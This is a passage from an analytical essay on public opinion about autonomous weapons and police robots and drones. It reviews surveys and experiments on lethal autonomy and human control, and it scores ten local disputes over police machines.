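*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tests more combinations of force and automation than any other study, though in war rather than policing. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in early 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the AI did progressively more by itself. The figures below are simple averages of the nine countries' mean ratings.

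| Role of the AI | Non-lethal use | Lethal use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzes information | 5.27 (finding enemy supply routes) | 5.05 (finding targets for air strikes) | 0.22 |
| Makes suggestions during combat | 5.15 (evacuation routes) | 4.92 (ways to attack) | 0.23 |
| Acts by itself | 5.10 (drones that jam communications) | 4.51 (a defense system that destroys enemy units) | 0.59 |

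Letting the AI act, rather than only suggest actions, lowered the average rating by about 0.06 points for the non-lethal uses and 0.42 for the lethal ones. The autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, with ratings from 3.89 in the United Kingdom to 5.06 in Taiwan. People seem to object a little to lethal force and hardly at all to automation, but more strongly to the two together.

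The six uses are different tasks, so the comparison is less clean than it looks in the grid. People may like evacuation routes because they save soldiers, whatever role the AI plays in choosing them. Only the lethal defense system was described as acting "without human intervention". The jamming drones were described as controlled by an AI system, and some participants may have imagined an officer watching them. Part of the apparent interaction could therefore come from the wording. But the lethal system was defensive, and the researchers expect that an autonomous weapon built for attack would have met more principled opposition.

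Jungherr and colleagues also give the midpoint of their 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. They describe the British rating of 3.89 as below the midpoint, which is true only if the midpoint is 4. The mistake changes little, because the other 53 country ratings are all above 4.

The country averages probably overstate support somewhat because they leave out people who gave no ratings, and people with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to give none. In France, 28.5 percent of participants said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China.

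### What predicted people's ratings

To measure principled opposition, the researchers asked whether participants agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and that using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. They also asked about the benefits and risks of AI for society and about military force in general. Each coefficient below is the number of points a person's rating tends to change when one attitude is one standard deviation stronger and the others are held equal.

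| Attitude | Average of all six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is a risk to society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition to killer robots barely predicted how people rated the six uses overall, and it predicted only slightly lower ratings of the autonomous lethal system. People who reject killer robots on moral grounds do not seem to extend the objection to AI that analyzes satellite images or suggests targets to a person. If the same holds in policing, campaigners who call every police robot a killer robot will persuade fewer people than they might expect.

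The belief that AI benefits society was by far the strongest predictor of people's ratings, much as perceived benefit outweighed risk in the German surveys of AI in general. But the researchers asked about benefits such as economic growth and better government planning, not about what the weapon would achieve, so the result may only show that people who like AI like it in any use. People who favored the use of military force also gave higher ratings, by 0.23 points on the average of all six.

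Surprisingly, people who thought AI riskier were slightly more favorable to military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may want their own country to have a dangerous technology that its rivals are developing. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers on any survey scale, which would make unrelated attitudes look positively linked. This habit would also hide some of the link between principled opposition and low ratings, so the true coefficients for that opposition may be more negative than −0.02 and −0.17.

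Many participants gave answers that are hard to reconcile. Americans' average agreement that machines should "never" make life-and-death decisions without human control was 6.05 out of 7. Yet they gave a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention an average rating of 4.31, on the favorable side of the scale. Spaniards' answers averaged 6.09 and 4.87. Perhaps participants pictured the system shooting at missiles or vehicles rather than at people. Or they may have agreed with "never" as a principle but found it harder to apply to a specific machine with an obvious use.

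### Polls with a single question

Earlier polls mostly asked only about autonomous lethal weapons. An influential 2013 poll commissioned by the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55 percent of 1,000 Americans opposed such weapons, with nearly 40 percent of all respondents strongly opposed, and that 53 percent supported the new campaign to ban them, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. This suggests that opposition is not limited to people unfamiliar with weapons.

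Later international polls found a similar majority. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports that 52 percent of respondents in the United States and 60 percent in China were opposed, but half of Indians were in favor. Ipsos repeated the poll in 28 countries in December 2020 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and 62 percent were opposed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021).

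Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argued in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that such questions mix up views of autonomy with views of weapons. A pacifist would oppose an autonomous tank, but also an ordinary one. In his own experiment, opposition weakened when autonomous weapons had more military use than the alternatives. Carpenter thought his scenarios were biased in favor of the robots, which Horowitz denied.

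Pacifism alone can't explain the polls, because most people are not pacifists. But the 62 percent who oppose autonomous weapons may include some who would object to the weapons even without automation.

### A choice between two drones

In *Algorithmic Aversion*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) kept the force the same and varied only who controlled it. They asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group, in Nigeria. The commander learns of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with one of two drones. A human pilot picks the target for one, and a computer program picks the target for the other "without further human input". Either drone might kill civilians by mistake.

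The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. One group received no information about how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. The other four learned that earlier operations had shown the risk to be equal for both drones or higher for the remote-controlled one. Participants then chose between the drones, and those who chose neither had to pick one anyway.

Only 7 percent of those who learned nothing about the risks chose the autonomous drone. The researchers reported the other differences as odds ratios. Odds are the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other, so 7 percent corresponds to odds of 7 to 93. Multiplying those odds by each ratio and converting the results back to percentages gives the approximate figures in the last column.

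| What participants learned | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the risks | | 7% |
| The risks were equal | 2.0 times | 13% |
| The remote-controlled drone was somewhat riskier | 10.2 times | 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone was much riskier | 1.2 times (not statistically significant) | 66% |

Roughly half the participants switched from the human pilot to the machine when given one sentence about relative risk, and hardly anyone else switched when the difference in risk was larger.

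A separate survey of 300 Americans helps explain the starting point of 7 percent. Respondents guessed that, in the same scenario, the autonomous drone would have about a 55 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, compared with 37 percent for the remote-controlled one. Many people who seem to object to automation are therefore assuming that it makes more mistakes. Several participants said they doubted that a program could tell enemies from civilians.

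Expected error doesn't fully explain the preference for a human pilot. When participants were told that the risks were equal, roughly seven in eight still wanted the human. Some may not have believed the figures. Others may have seen no reason to give up human judgment if they gained nothing by it. This was presumably the view of one participant, who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands."

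### Responsibility and dignity

Campaigners often argue that nobody would be responsible when an autonomous weapon killed the wrong person. *Algorithmic Aversion* tested whether this worried the public by telling one group that the risks were equal and also that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The assurance about accountability made no significant difference to their choice of drone. Only 8 of the 216 people who were told nothing about the risks mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

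Yet in another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent said it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone. They were no more likely than the other respondents to prefer a human pilot. Most people evidently see the problem when asked about it, but few base their preference on it.

To test the argument from dignity, the researchers asked 836 of the original participants a month later whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. Those who cared more about dignity were more likely to have chosen the remote-controlled drone. The link disappeared in the groups who had learned that this drone was riskier, and it did not hold when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population.

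In the survey of 1,037 people, 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing, but 71 percent saw no difference in dignity. Christof Heyns, the UN expert, made dignity central to his case against police machines. Americans seem to share some of his discomfort without describing it in terms of dignity. "Humans have compassion, computers don't," one participant wrote. The California court said something similar about the pistol wired to a garage door, that such devices are without mercy.

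### Do the results hold outside the United States?

The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal* (2026). They also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, because the earlier American experiments had often used terrorists, whom people may be more willing to kill by any means. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that information about errors affected people similarly in all four countries. The kind of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese participants were the most favorable to autonomous weapons, which fits the high Chinese ratings in the nine-country survey.

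This makes it less likely that sensitivity to error is peculiar to Americans or a reaction to terrorists. It doesn't show that people would react the same way when the target is a police suspect rather than a wartime enemy.

### Trust and blame

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much a military system did without a human. Greater autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was, but it reduced interpersonal trust, the kind that people place in one another. It also reduced how much people blamed a drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians.

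The finding on reliability seems to conflict with the guesses of 55 and 37 percent. The Americans who made those guesses judged both drones side by side, which encourages people to look for a difference. Someone who reads about only one machine may not consider whether a human would do better. Police proposals usually reach the public as a description of one robot or drone, although opponents are quick to compare it with a human.

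People might also blame an officer less if a police machine acting on its own hurt the wrong person. That seems fair to the officer, who did not choose the target. But it could leave the injured person with less public support for punishing anyone, unless people blamed the chief who deployed the machine. The experiments don't show whom people would blame instead.

### A fixed objection or a judgment about error?

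The evidence fits two readings. People may think it is wrong for a machine to decide to hurt someone, however well it decides. Or they may expect the machine to decide badly, and would change their minds if it decided better than a person.

The reasons people give suggest that their objection doesn't depend on how well the machines perform. In the Ipsos poll of December 2020, 66 percent of those who opposed autonomous weapons said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, while 42 percent worried about technical failures. Psychologists have found that people dislike machines making moral decisions more broadly, even when the decisions turn out well. There is also evidence that some weapons repel people regardless of their results. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) describes an experiment that randomly varied the expected civilian deaths, the effectiveness and the type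 of weapon in military strikes. Civilian deaths mattered most to Americans, but the type of weapon mattered in its own right.

People's choices suggest that most objections rest on a judgment about error. If most objections were fixed, the share choosing the autonomous drone could not have risen from about 13 to 61 percent. Stated reasons are a poor guide here, since someone who says a machine must never decide to kill may not have considered a case in which the human kills more civilians.

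People probably differ in how firmly they object to automation. About a third of participants kept choosing the human pilot even when he was much more likely to hit civilians. That is a rough estimate of how many Americans have a fixed objection, and it may be too high because it includes anyone who ignored or disbelieved the figures. A larger group prefers a human when all else is equal but will give that up to save lives. Their preference may still be moral, just as someone who breaks a promise to save a life may still care about keeping promises.

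Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to measure how large an advantage an AI needs before people choose it over humans. They planned to ask about 1,500 Americans to choose between human decisions and an AI that would either control weapons or act as a judge, with or without human oversight. The AI would start out equal to the humans. The researchers would then raise its advantage in steps from 1 percent to 30 percent, and up to 100 percent for people who still refused. Anyone who refused at every step on every measure would be classed as a "never-switcher", someone with a fixed objection.

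Participants can also give up some or all of a small bonus to raise or lower a $100 donation to a campaign against the technology, which is a sensible way to test whether their stated views are sincere. Chan and Kurtis registered the plan in May 2026 and do not seem to have published results yet.

The finding that better performance wins people over may not help a police department much. Participants in the drone experiment got their error rates from researchers who had nothing to sell, whereas residents would get them from the police or the manufacturer. In Minneapolis, Skydio overestimated how many calls its drones could reach quickly, and critics of the police had little reason to trust the next figure.

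The experiments also tested only one kind of error, hitting the wrong person. Like the pistol in the California garage, a police robot could hit the intended person and still use unnecessary force, for instance on someone who was about to surrender. Nobody has tested how much the public cares about this second kind of error.

When participants in the drone experiment knew nothing about the risks, 93 percent preferred the drone that a pilot controlled remotely. They had to choose between two drones, so their answers don't show that they wanted either. The robots that San Francisco banned were also remotely controlled, so dislike of automation can't by itself explain the opposition there. Opponents must have objected to something else, such as the lethal force or the police themselves, unless they misunderstood the proposal. Some may have, since the phrase "killer robots" suggests machines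 that make their own decisions.

### An experiment on police machines

No published experiment seems to vary both the force a police machine uses and who decides to use it. The nearest studies either covered unarmed police drones or surveyed police officers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,194 Chinese officers about two humanoid robots, a "service robot" for community policing and one for fighting crime. The survey did not include the people the robots would confront, and the two robots differed in more than their use of force.

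A better experiment would combine three levels of force (a camera only, pepper spray and a gun) with three kinds of control: an officer operates the machine remotely, software recommends an action and an officer approves it, or the machine acts alone. Each participant would read about one of the nine machines in the same situation, such as a man with a rifle who is alone in his apartment and has fired through the door. Another group would read about officers going in themselves. Without this group, the researchers could not tell whether people disliked the machine or any use of force against the man.

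The researchers would tell every participant how often the machine hurts the wrong person and how often it uses force that proves unnecessary. They would give the same rates for all nine machines, so that participants could not assume the autonomous ones were worse. Then they could lower these rates step by step, as Chan and Kurtis planned, to see who changes their mind and who never does. They should repeat the test with a protest in place of the siege, because Americans judge force at protests differently.

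Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose researchers want to know whether removing the officer reduces support by 10 points more with a gun than with pepper spray. They have to compare two differences, which involves four groups. With *n* people in each group and support near 50 percent, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the result) is about 1/√*n*. The experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, at the usual standard of significance, if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Setting 2.8/√*n* equal to 0.10 gives about 780 people per group, or roughly 7,000 for all nine machines. An experiment with a few hundred people per group, like most of those on military drones, could easily miss a difference of that size.

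A national sample of 7,000 would still include very few people from places like north Minneapolis, where police would be most likely to use the machines, so it would mostly measure what Americans think of armed robots in other people's neighborhoods. To learn what residents of those places think, researchers would have to recruit extra participants there and name their actual police department in the scenario.

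## How well do dread and control explain which police machines were rejected?

Dread and loss of control could explain why San Francisco banned robots that kill. They explain less well why Minneapolis refused drones that only film, or why so few people protested in Dallas, where police killed a man with a robot. People may instead be judging the police more than the machine, or the result may depend on whether police have to win a public vote.

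### Scoring ten cases

The table scores ten cases from 0 to 2 on five qualities. The scores are the author's judgments, made after the results were known, and someone else could reasonably score many of the cases a point higher or lower.

- **Injury:** 0 for an unarmed machine, 1 for a less-lethal weapon, 2 for a machine that police could use to kill.
- **Lack of control:** 0 if the people exposed had elected representatives who set firm limits, 1 if those representatives had a say but police kept wide discretion, 2 if they had no say beforehand.
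- **Novelty:** 0 for a familiar machine, 1 if other police already used it, 2 if hardly any did.
- **Distrust of the operator:** 0 for little, 1 for some, 2 for a long-standing conflict.
- **Visible benefit:** 0 if the benefit was hypothetical or went to someone else, 1 if police had some evidence for it, 2 if the public had seen it.

The total adds the first four scores and subtracts the benefit, so it can run from −2 to 8. If people reject machines that alarm them, refusals should be more common among machines with high totals.

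| Case | Injury | Lack of control | Novelty | Distrust | Benefit | Total | Public vote required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, explosive on a robot, 2016 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | No | Used |
| New York, robot dog, 2021 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | No | Withdrawn |
| Oakland, shotgun on a robot, 2022 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Oakland, pepper spray on a robot, 2022 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Yes | Kept |
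| San Francisco, lethal robots, 2022 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | Yes | Refused |
| New York, robot dogs, 2023 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | No | Went ahead |
| Los Angeles, robot dog, 2023 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Accepted |
| Haryana, tear-gas drones, 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | No | Used |
| Minneapolis, drones for 911 calls, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Refused |
| St. Paul, more drones, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | Withdrawn |

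San Francisco's robots score 2 for injury because police wanted to be able to kill with them. They score 1 for lack of control because elected supervisors would review the policy every year but three commanders would make the decisions. Novelty and distrust each score 2, and the benefit scores 0 because police had no specific plan. The total is 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 0 = 7.

St. Paul's drones carried no weapon and were already flying, its police had a milder reputation than those in Minneapolis, and residents had just watched a video of a drone helping to rescue a child. The total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Both St. Paul and San Francisco turned the police down, even though St. Paul has the lowest total in the table and San Francisco has one of the highest.

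### Where the dread explanation works and where it fails

The best evidence for dread comes from Oakland, where the police proposed arming their robots with a shotgun and with pepper spray. Both proposals fell under the same state law, and residents had the same reasons to distrust the police. After a backlash, the police dropped the shotgun but kept the pepper spray. Only the severity of the force differed between the two proposals, so neither distrust nor the required vote can explain the different results. But the police may have given up the shotgun to keep the spray, in which case the spray might have been rejected if proposed alone.

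San Francisco shows a similar split over a longer period. Its supervisors banned lethal robots in 2022, and fifteen months later its voters gave the police more freedom to use unarmed drones.

Across all ten cases, however, dread and control do not predict which machines were rejected. The combined score for injury and lack of control averages 2.0 for the five machines that police lost and 2.4 for the five they got. The Dallas machine has the highest score and the Haryana machine is tied for second, yet police used both. Scoring Dallas 0 for lack of control, because the gunman could have surrendered, only makes the two averages equal.

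Los Angeles and Minneapolis have identical scores, and both councils had to vote, but only Los Angeles accepted its machine. The deciding factor was probably the drone company's sales to immigration authorities and the Israeli military, which none of the five qualities measures.

A theory based on autonomy alone does worse. It predicts that people will accept a machine as long as a human decides each use of force. Nobody proposed an autonomous weapon in any of the ten cases, yet police lost five of them. Three of the five rejected machines carried no weapon, so there was no decision about force to delegate. Some opponents may have feared that autonomous weapons would come next, but then they were objecting to something police had not proposed.

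### Trust in police, or a vote they could lose?

In the table, distrust explains the rejections no better than dread does, since it averages 1.8 in both groups. This is partly because nearly all the cases involve police whom many residents already distrusted, so distrust varies little among them. Minnetonka, a Minneapolis suburb that started sending drones to 911 calls without much trouble, would have supported the trust explanation if it had been included.

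Trust also doesn't easily explain what happened in New York. The police department lost its robot dog in 2021 and got it back in 2023, though nothing suggests that residents trusted the department much more by then. The city did have a new mayor who wanted the robots.

Whether police needed a vote matches the results better. Police lost four of the six cases that required a vote and one of the four that didn't. With so few cases, this could easily be chance. If the five losses were spread at random among the ten cases, at least four would fall among the six that required a vote 26 percent of the time (66 of 252 possible arrangements).

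Still, other evidence suggests that votes matter. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) reports that public anger has turned routine hearings into fights in cities such as Berkeley, Santa Ana and Stockton, and attributes this partly to the public approvals that AB 481 requires. A chief may also drop a proposal before a vote. DroneXL (2025) describes a California department that withdrew its drone proposal while it still needed the city manager's approval and review by two oversight bodies.

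But people don't object to a police machine just because it is put to a vote. *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026) reports that the New Orleans city council unanimously required quarterly public reports on drone flights while police went ahead with plans for more flights. BirminghamWatch's *City Council advances drone program to aid Birmingham Police responses* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the council in Birmingham, Alabama, advanced a drone program meant to give officers information while they are on their way to emergencies.

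Police can also avoid the vote. In *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*, the American Friends Service Committee accused San Francisco's police of buying drones without the approval that state law requires. It also said the department published its first annual equipment report about five months late.

The three explanations also overlap. Places where many people distrust the police are more likely to pass laws that require a vote, so some of the apparent effect of voting may come from distrust. A required vote also gives residents more control over a machine, which should make them less worried about it, yet police lost more often where a vote was required.

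Most likely, dread and distrust affect how many people object and how strongly, while a vote affects whether their objections can stop police from using a machine. Psychologists' research on risk was never meant to predict whether objections succeed, so it may describe fairly well what people in Dallas or Haryana felt, even though police there used their machines anyway.

### Most machines arrive without a dispute

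The ten cases are a poor sample of what happens when police want a robot or a drone, because nearly all of them became news through a protest, a vote or a death. Half of them ended in defeat for the police, though such defeats are rare among police machines overall.

Drones are now ordinary police equipment. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (2020) counted at least 1,578 state and local agencies with drones, and about 70 percent of those agencies were in law enforcement. Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025) found that almost every major metropolitan area had a police agency with drones, including Seattle's, where the city police had none but several suburban departments flew them.

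The current number of police drone programs is uncertain. DroneXL (2025) put it at about 1,500 in late 2024, then a year later reported a police drone association's figure of 6,000. Different ways of counting probably explain part of the jump. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so between 8 and 33 percent of them have drones.

Drones that fly to 911 calls, which Minneapolis refused, are spreading fastest. Police need a federal waiver to fly them beyond the pilot's sight, and the Federal Aviation Administration simplified the process in April 2025. It had granted 976 such waivers since 2018, EFF reports, and by February 2026 more than 1,000 further agencies had one. Not every agency with a waiver has started a program.

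Ground robots are also common. The same drone center counted over 1,000 in American police hands by 2016. Gettinger's *Robot Cops Near You* reports that 201 agencies had a bomb-disposal robot from the military's surplus program in 2015, the year before the Dallas killing. Robot dogs are rarer. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) reports that more than 60 bomb squads and tactical teams in the United States and Canada use Spot. Because that count includes tactical teams and Canadian users, the share of the 466 American bomb squads that have one is below about 13 percent.

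Nobody seems to have counted how many cities have refused police drones. Even a hundred refusals would be about 6 percent of decisions if there are 1,500 programs, and under 2 percent if there are 6,000.

*Drone Programs in Tennessee Public Safety Agencies* (Su, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 73 police, fire and emergency agencies, of which 37 had drones and 12 planned to get them. Among those without drones, 17 cited a lack of money and 10 a lack of staff. None cited privacy concerns or weak community support. But no agency with drones said it had used residents' input to write its policy, so chiefs may not have heard objections because they had not asked.

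California required its police departments to seek approval for their military-style equipment. Har and Lauer reported in December 2022 that more than 500 departments were doing so, but that police in only two cities, San Francisco and Oakland, had publicly discussed using armed robots. Many of the policies already approved were vague about armed robots, so some departments may think they have permission that no council knowingly gave.

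Police in Maine used robots to deliver explosives in at least two standoffs. In Dixmont in 2018, a charge meant to knock down an outside wall collapsed the roof of the house, and the man inside was then shot twice but survived. In 2020, police blew a door off a home and killed the suspect when he came out shooting. Police aimed the explosives at buildings, not people, but both cases were far more dangerous than a drone filming a prowler, and neither started a national argument.

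Studying only machines that caused disputes also leaves out those that police never asked for. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told the Associated Press that companies had developed body cameras with facial recognition and mines for ending standoffs, but departments didn't want them. He attributed this to communities' dislike of so much surveillance. If he is right, the public stops some machines without a protest or a vote, and a list of disputes understates the public's influence.

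The table can therefore help explain why some disputes ended in refusal and others didn't, but not why most police machines never cause a dispute. Dread might explain that better, since the great majority of these machines carry no weapon, but the reason might also be that most residents never hear about them.

### How long do refusals last?

| Limit | What it covers | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|
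| Virginia's drone law | Armed drones | Since 2013 |
| Maine's drone law | Armed drones | Since 2015 |
| San Francisco's robot ban | Lethal robots | Since December 2022 |
| San Francisco's 2019 surveillance law | Unarmed drones and cameras | About five years, until voters loosened it |
| New York's withdrawal | Unarmed robot dog | Two years |
| Portland, Maine's refusal | One unarmed drone | Four months |

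The limits on weapons have all survived, while none of the limits on unarmed machines have lasted. This fits the dread explanation better than anything in the ten scored cases. Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) described the ban as a pause while a committee reconsidered, but it has now lasted almost four years. The city's limits on drones were an ordinary law, but they ended first.

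Some explanations are more mundane. Police ask for armed machines much less often than for cameras, so there has been little pressure to lift the bans on weapons. New York canceled a contract for robot dogs but never had a rule against them, and Portland's council had refused only a single purchase, so both decisions were easy to reverse.

A refusal can also be partial from the start. In November 2026 the council in Fitchburg, Wisconsin, blocked a $1.8 million package of license plate readers, drones and camera-sharing software. Hours later it set aside money for a police information center in the following year's budget, according to Focal News' *Fitchburg Council Blocks $1.8M Police Surveillance Package* (2026).

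Police have an advantage because they can ask for a machine again every year, while opponents have to win every time. People also seem to become attached to what they already have. The National Policing Institute's *The public has an opinion on ALPR cameras* surveyed 1,435 American adults and found that 54 percent opposed police license plate readers in their community and 35 percent supported them. Yet nearly 60 percent would keep existing programs, according to Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026). If the same is true of drones, a free trial like the one in Minneapolis could be very valuable to the company offering it, and opponents were right to fight it before it began.

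But approving a machine doesn't end the argument over it. In October 2026 San Francisco's Police Commission resisted an order that critics said would have let police use drones on routine patrol and to watch protests, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026). GrowSF (2026), an advocacy group that supports police technology, reported that by October 23 the commission had approved rules limiting drone surveillance and how long police keep the footage. The police union and the supervisors still had to consider the rules.

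### A loud minority or a majority?

The tiny minority who appear at hearings may or may not speak for a majority. Polls could settle this, but few relevant polls exist. Nobody seems to have polled San Franciscans on lethal robots before the two votes in 2022.

Police Chief William Scott said after the first vote that he was humbled by the "overwhelming support" of the mayor, the board and the people of the city. He had evidence of support only from the mayor and the board. The board reversed itself a week later, and Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) credited pressure from activists. A committed minority can move a board that fast whether or not most residents agree, so the reversal is weak evidence of what the majority wanted.

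The closest evidence is a national poll by Monmouth University (2013), which found that 52 percent of Americans would support armed drones in hostage situations and 44 percent would support them for patrolling the border. The poll was taken three years before Dallas and was about drones rather than robots, but it suggests that the country was about evenly divided on the kind of emergency that San Francisco's police described. San Francisco is more liberal than the country, so a majority there may well have been opposed.

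Americans do not reliably oppose lethal force by police, either. Good Authority, a political science site, describes survey respondents as quite willing to see police use lethal tactics against protesters, although some may have misunderstood the tactics they were asked about.

The results of polls on unarmed drones, like those of the 2014 survey of nine uses, depend heavily on the question. Monmouth University (2012) found 80 percent support for search and rescue, 67 percent for tracking down runaway criminals and 23 percent for issuing speeding tickets. The next year, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters about police work in general, and 65 percent were opposed (*65% Oppose Use of Drones for U.S. Police Work*). A council may therefore win majority support for using drones to find lost children even if most people oppose using them for "police work."

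In San Francisco, each side has paid for a more recent poll, and each poll's result favored the side that paid. Tulchin and Teter (2022) asked voters on behalf of the ACLU of Northern California whether police should have live access to private security cameras, and a strong majority said no. GrowSF's *72% of Voters Back Police Drones and Cameras* (2026) reports a poll of 662 voters, with a margin of error of 4.9 points, about using drones and cameras after a 911 call in an active investigation. Police1's *72% of San Francisco voters support police use of drones, live cameras* reports that 25 percent were opposed.

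The two results can both be right, since a live feed from someone's front door is more intrusive than a drone answering a call. Opinion may also have changed in four years. The election in between is a more reliable measure. Proposition E, which loosened the limits on police, passed with 54 percent of the vote, though it also changed the rules on car chases and police paperwork.

In Minneapolis, nobody at the hearing spoke in favor of the drones, but the council split evenly. That suggests opinion in the city was less one-sided than the hearing, though there seems to be no poll to check this against. In Fitchburg, a minority of council members may have been enough to block the package. Focal News reports a five-to-three vote against it but also says it fell short of a required two-thirds majority, which makes sense only if the five were in favor.

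None of this shows that the minorities should have lost. The people most likely to have a drone over their street may be a small part of a city, and the citywide majority who favor drones give up little themselves.

### What would refute the dread explanation?

So far, supporters of the dread explanation can account for almost any result. If a city refuses an unarmed drone, they can say residents saw it as a weapon, and if a city accepts an armed robot, they can say residents felt in control. The explanation is useful only if it rules some results out, so researchers would need to measure dread before a city decides.

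The simplest evidence against dread as an explanation would be a dozen councils voting on lethal police robots and approving them about as often as camera drones. The record so far points the other way, since both lethal proposals in the table that needed a vote failed, but two cases from neighboring cities in the same year prove very little.

Surveys could test the explanation well before a vote. Researchers could ask residents of several cities how catastrophic and how hard to control a proposed machine seems, how much they trust their police, and whether they support the machine. If people who trusted the police equally but gave very different dread ratings were equally likely to support the machine, dread would not explain their support.

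Researchers could also describe the same robot to everyone and change only the operator. New York's firefighters and police both bought robot dogs, but only the police met much protest. If people rated the robot uncontrollable when police had it and harmless when firefighters did, dread would be mostly a result of distrust. If the ratings stayed about the same but support fell when police had it, people would be objecting to the police, and dread would explain little of the opposition.

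Control should be tested separately from dread, because dread could matter even if control doesn't. A city could give an elected board in some neighborhoods the power to ground police drones at any time, then compare opinion in those neighborhoods with opinion in similar ones without a board. If residents believed their board could stop the drones but opposed them as strongly as residents of the other neighborhoods did, loss of control would not be the reason for their opposition.

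## Does requiring a human decision make machine enforcement acceptable?

Under most laws and company promises about armed police machines, a person will make the decision. North Dakota requires remote control, Atlanta's H.A.L.T. Act would allow AI tools under human oversight, and Axon said a trained person would decide on every shot from its stun-gun drone. The evidence that requiring human approval makes the public more willing to accept a machine is much stronger than the evidence that it stops the machine from hurting the wrong person.

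### How people rate human, machine and mixed decisions

Most people want humans and machines to decide together. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey about decisions such as hiring, medical diagnosis and prisoner release. The share who preferred a mix of human and AI decision-making fell from 72 to 67 percent, while the share who wanted only humans to decide rose from 18 to 26 percent. In the second wave, about 40 percent wanted only humans to make the most serious decisions, including prisoner release. Those people would presumably reject software that recommends force even if an officer had to approve it.

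British surveys about policing also show support for human checks. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that 81 percent of respondents wanted officers to review facial recognition matches manually. Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) reports that more than 60 percent of 10,114 people supported police use of AI, but they also wanted strong oversight.

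Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested how much a human has to do for people to see a government decision as fair. They randomly assigned 1,598 Americans to read about one of four ways of making such decisions. Each participant read about the same procedure in three settings: predicting violent crime in parts of a city, admitting students to a school, and choosing where refugees should live. Participants rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

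| Who decides | Crime prediction | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| An official who always does their own analysis as well as seeing the algorithm's | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| An algorithm that nobody can override | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

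The best and worst procedures differed by 0.56 points, about a third of a standard deviation, so the effect is modest. Even the algorithm that nobody could override scored above the midpoint of 4.

In the police setting, people rated an officer deciding alone no better than the algorithm. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that people had lost trust in officers after abuses such as the murder of George Floyd. But an officer and an algorithm together scored half a point higher than either alone, perhaps because participants wanted each to check the other.

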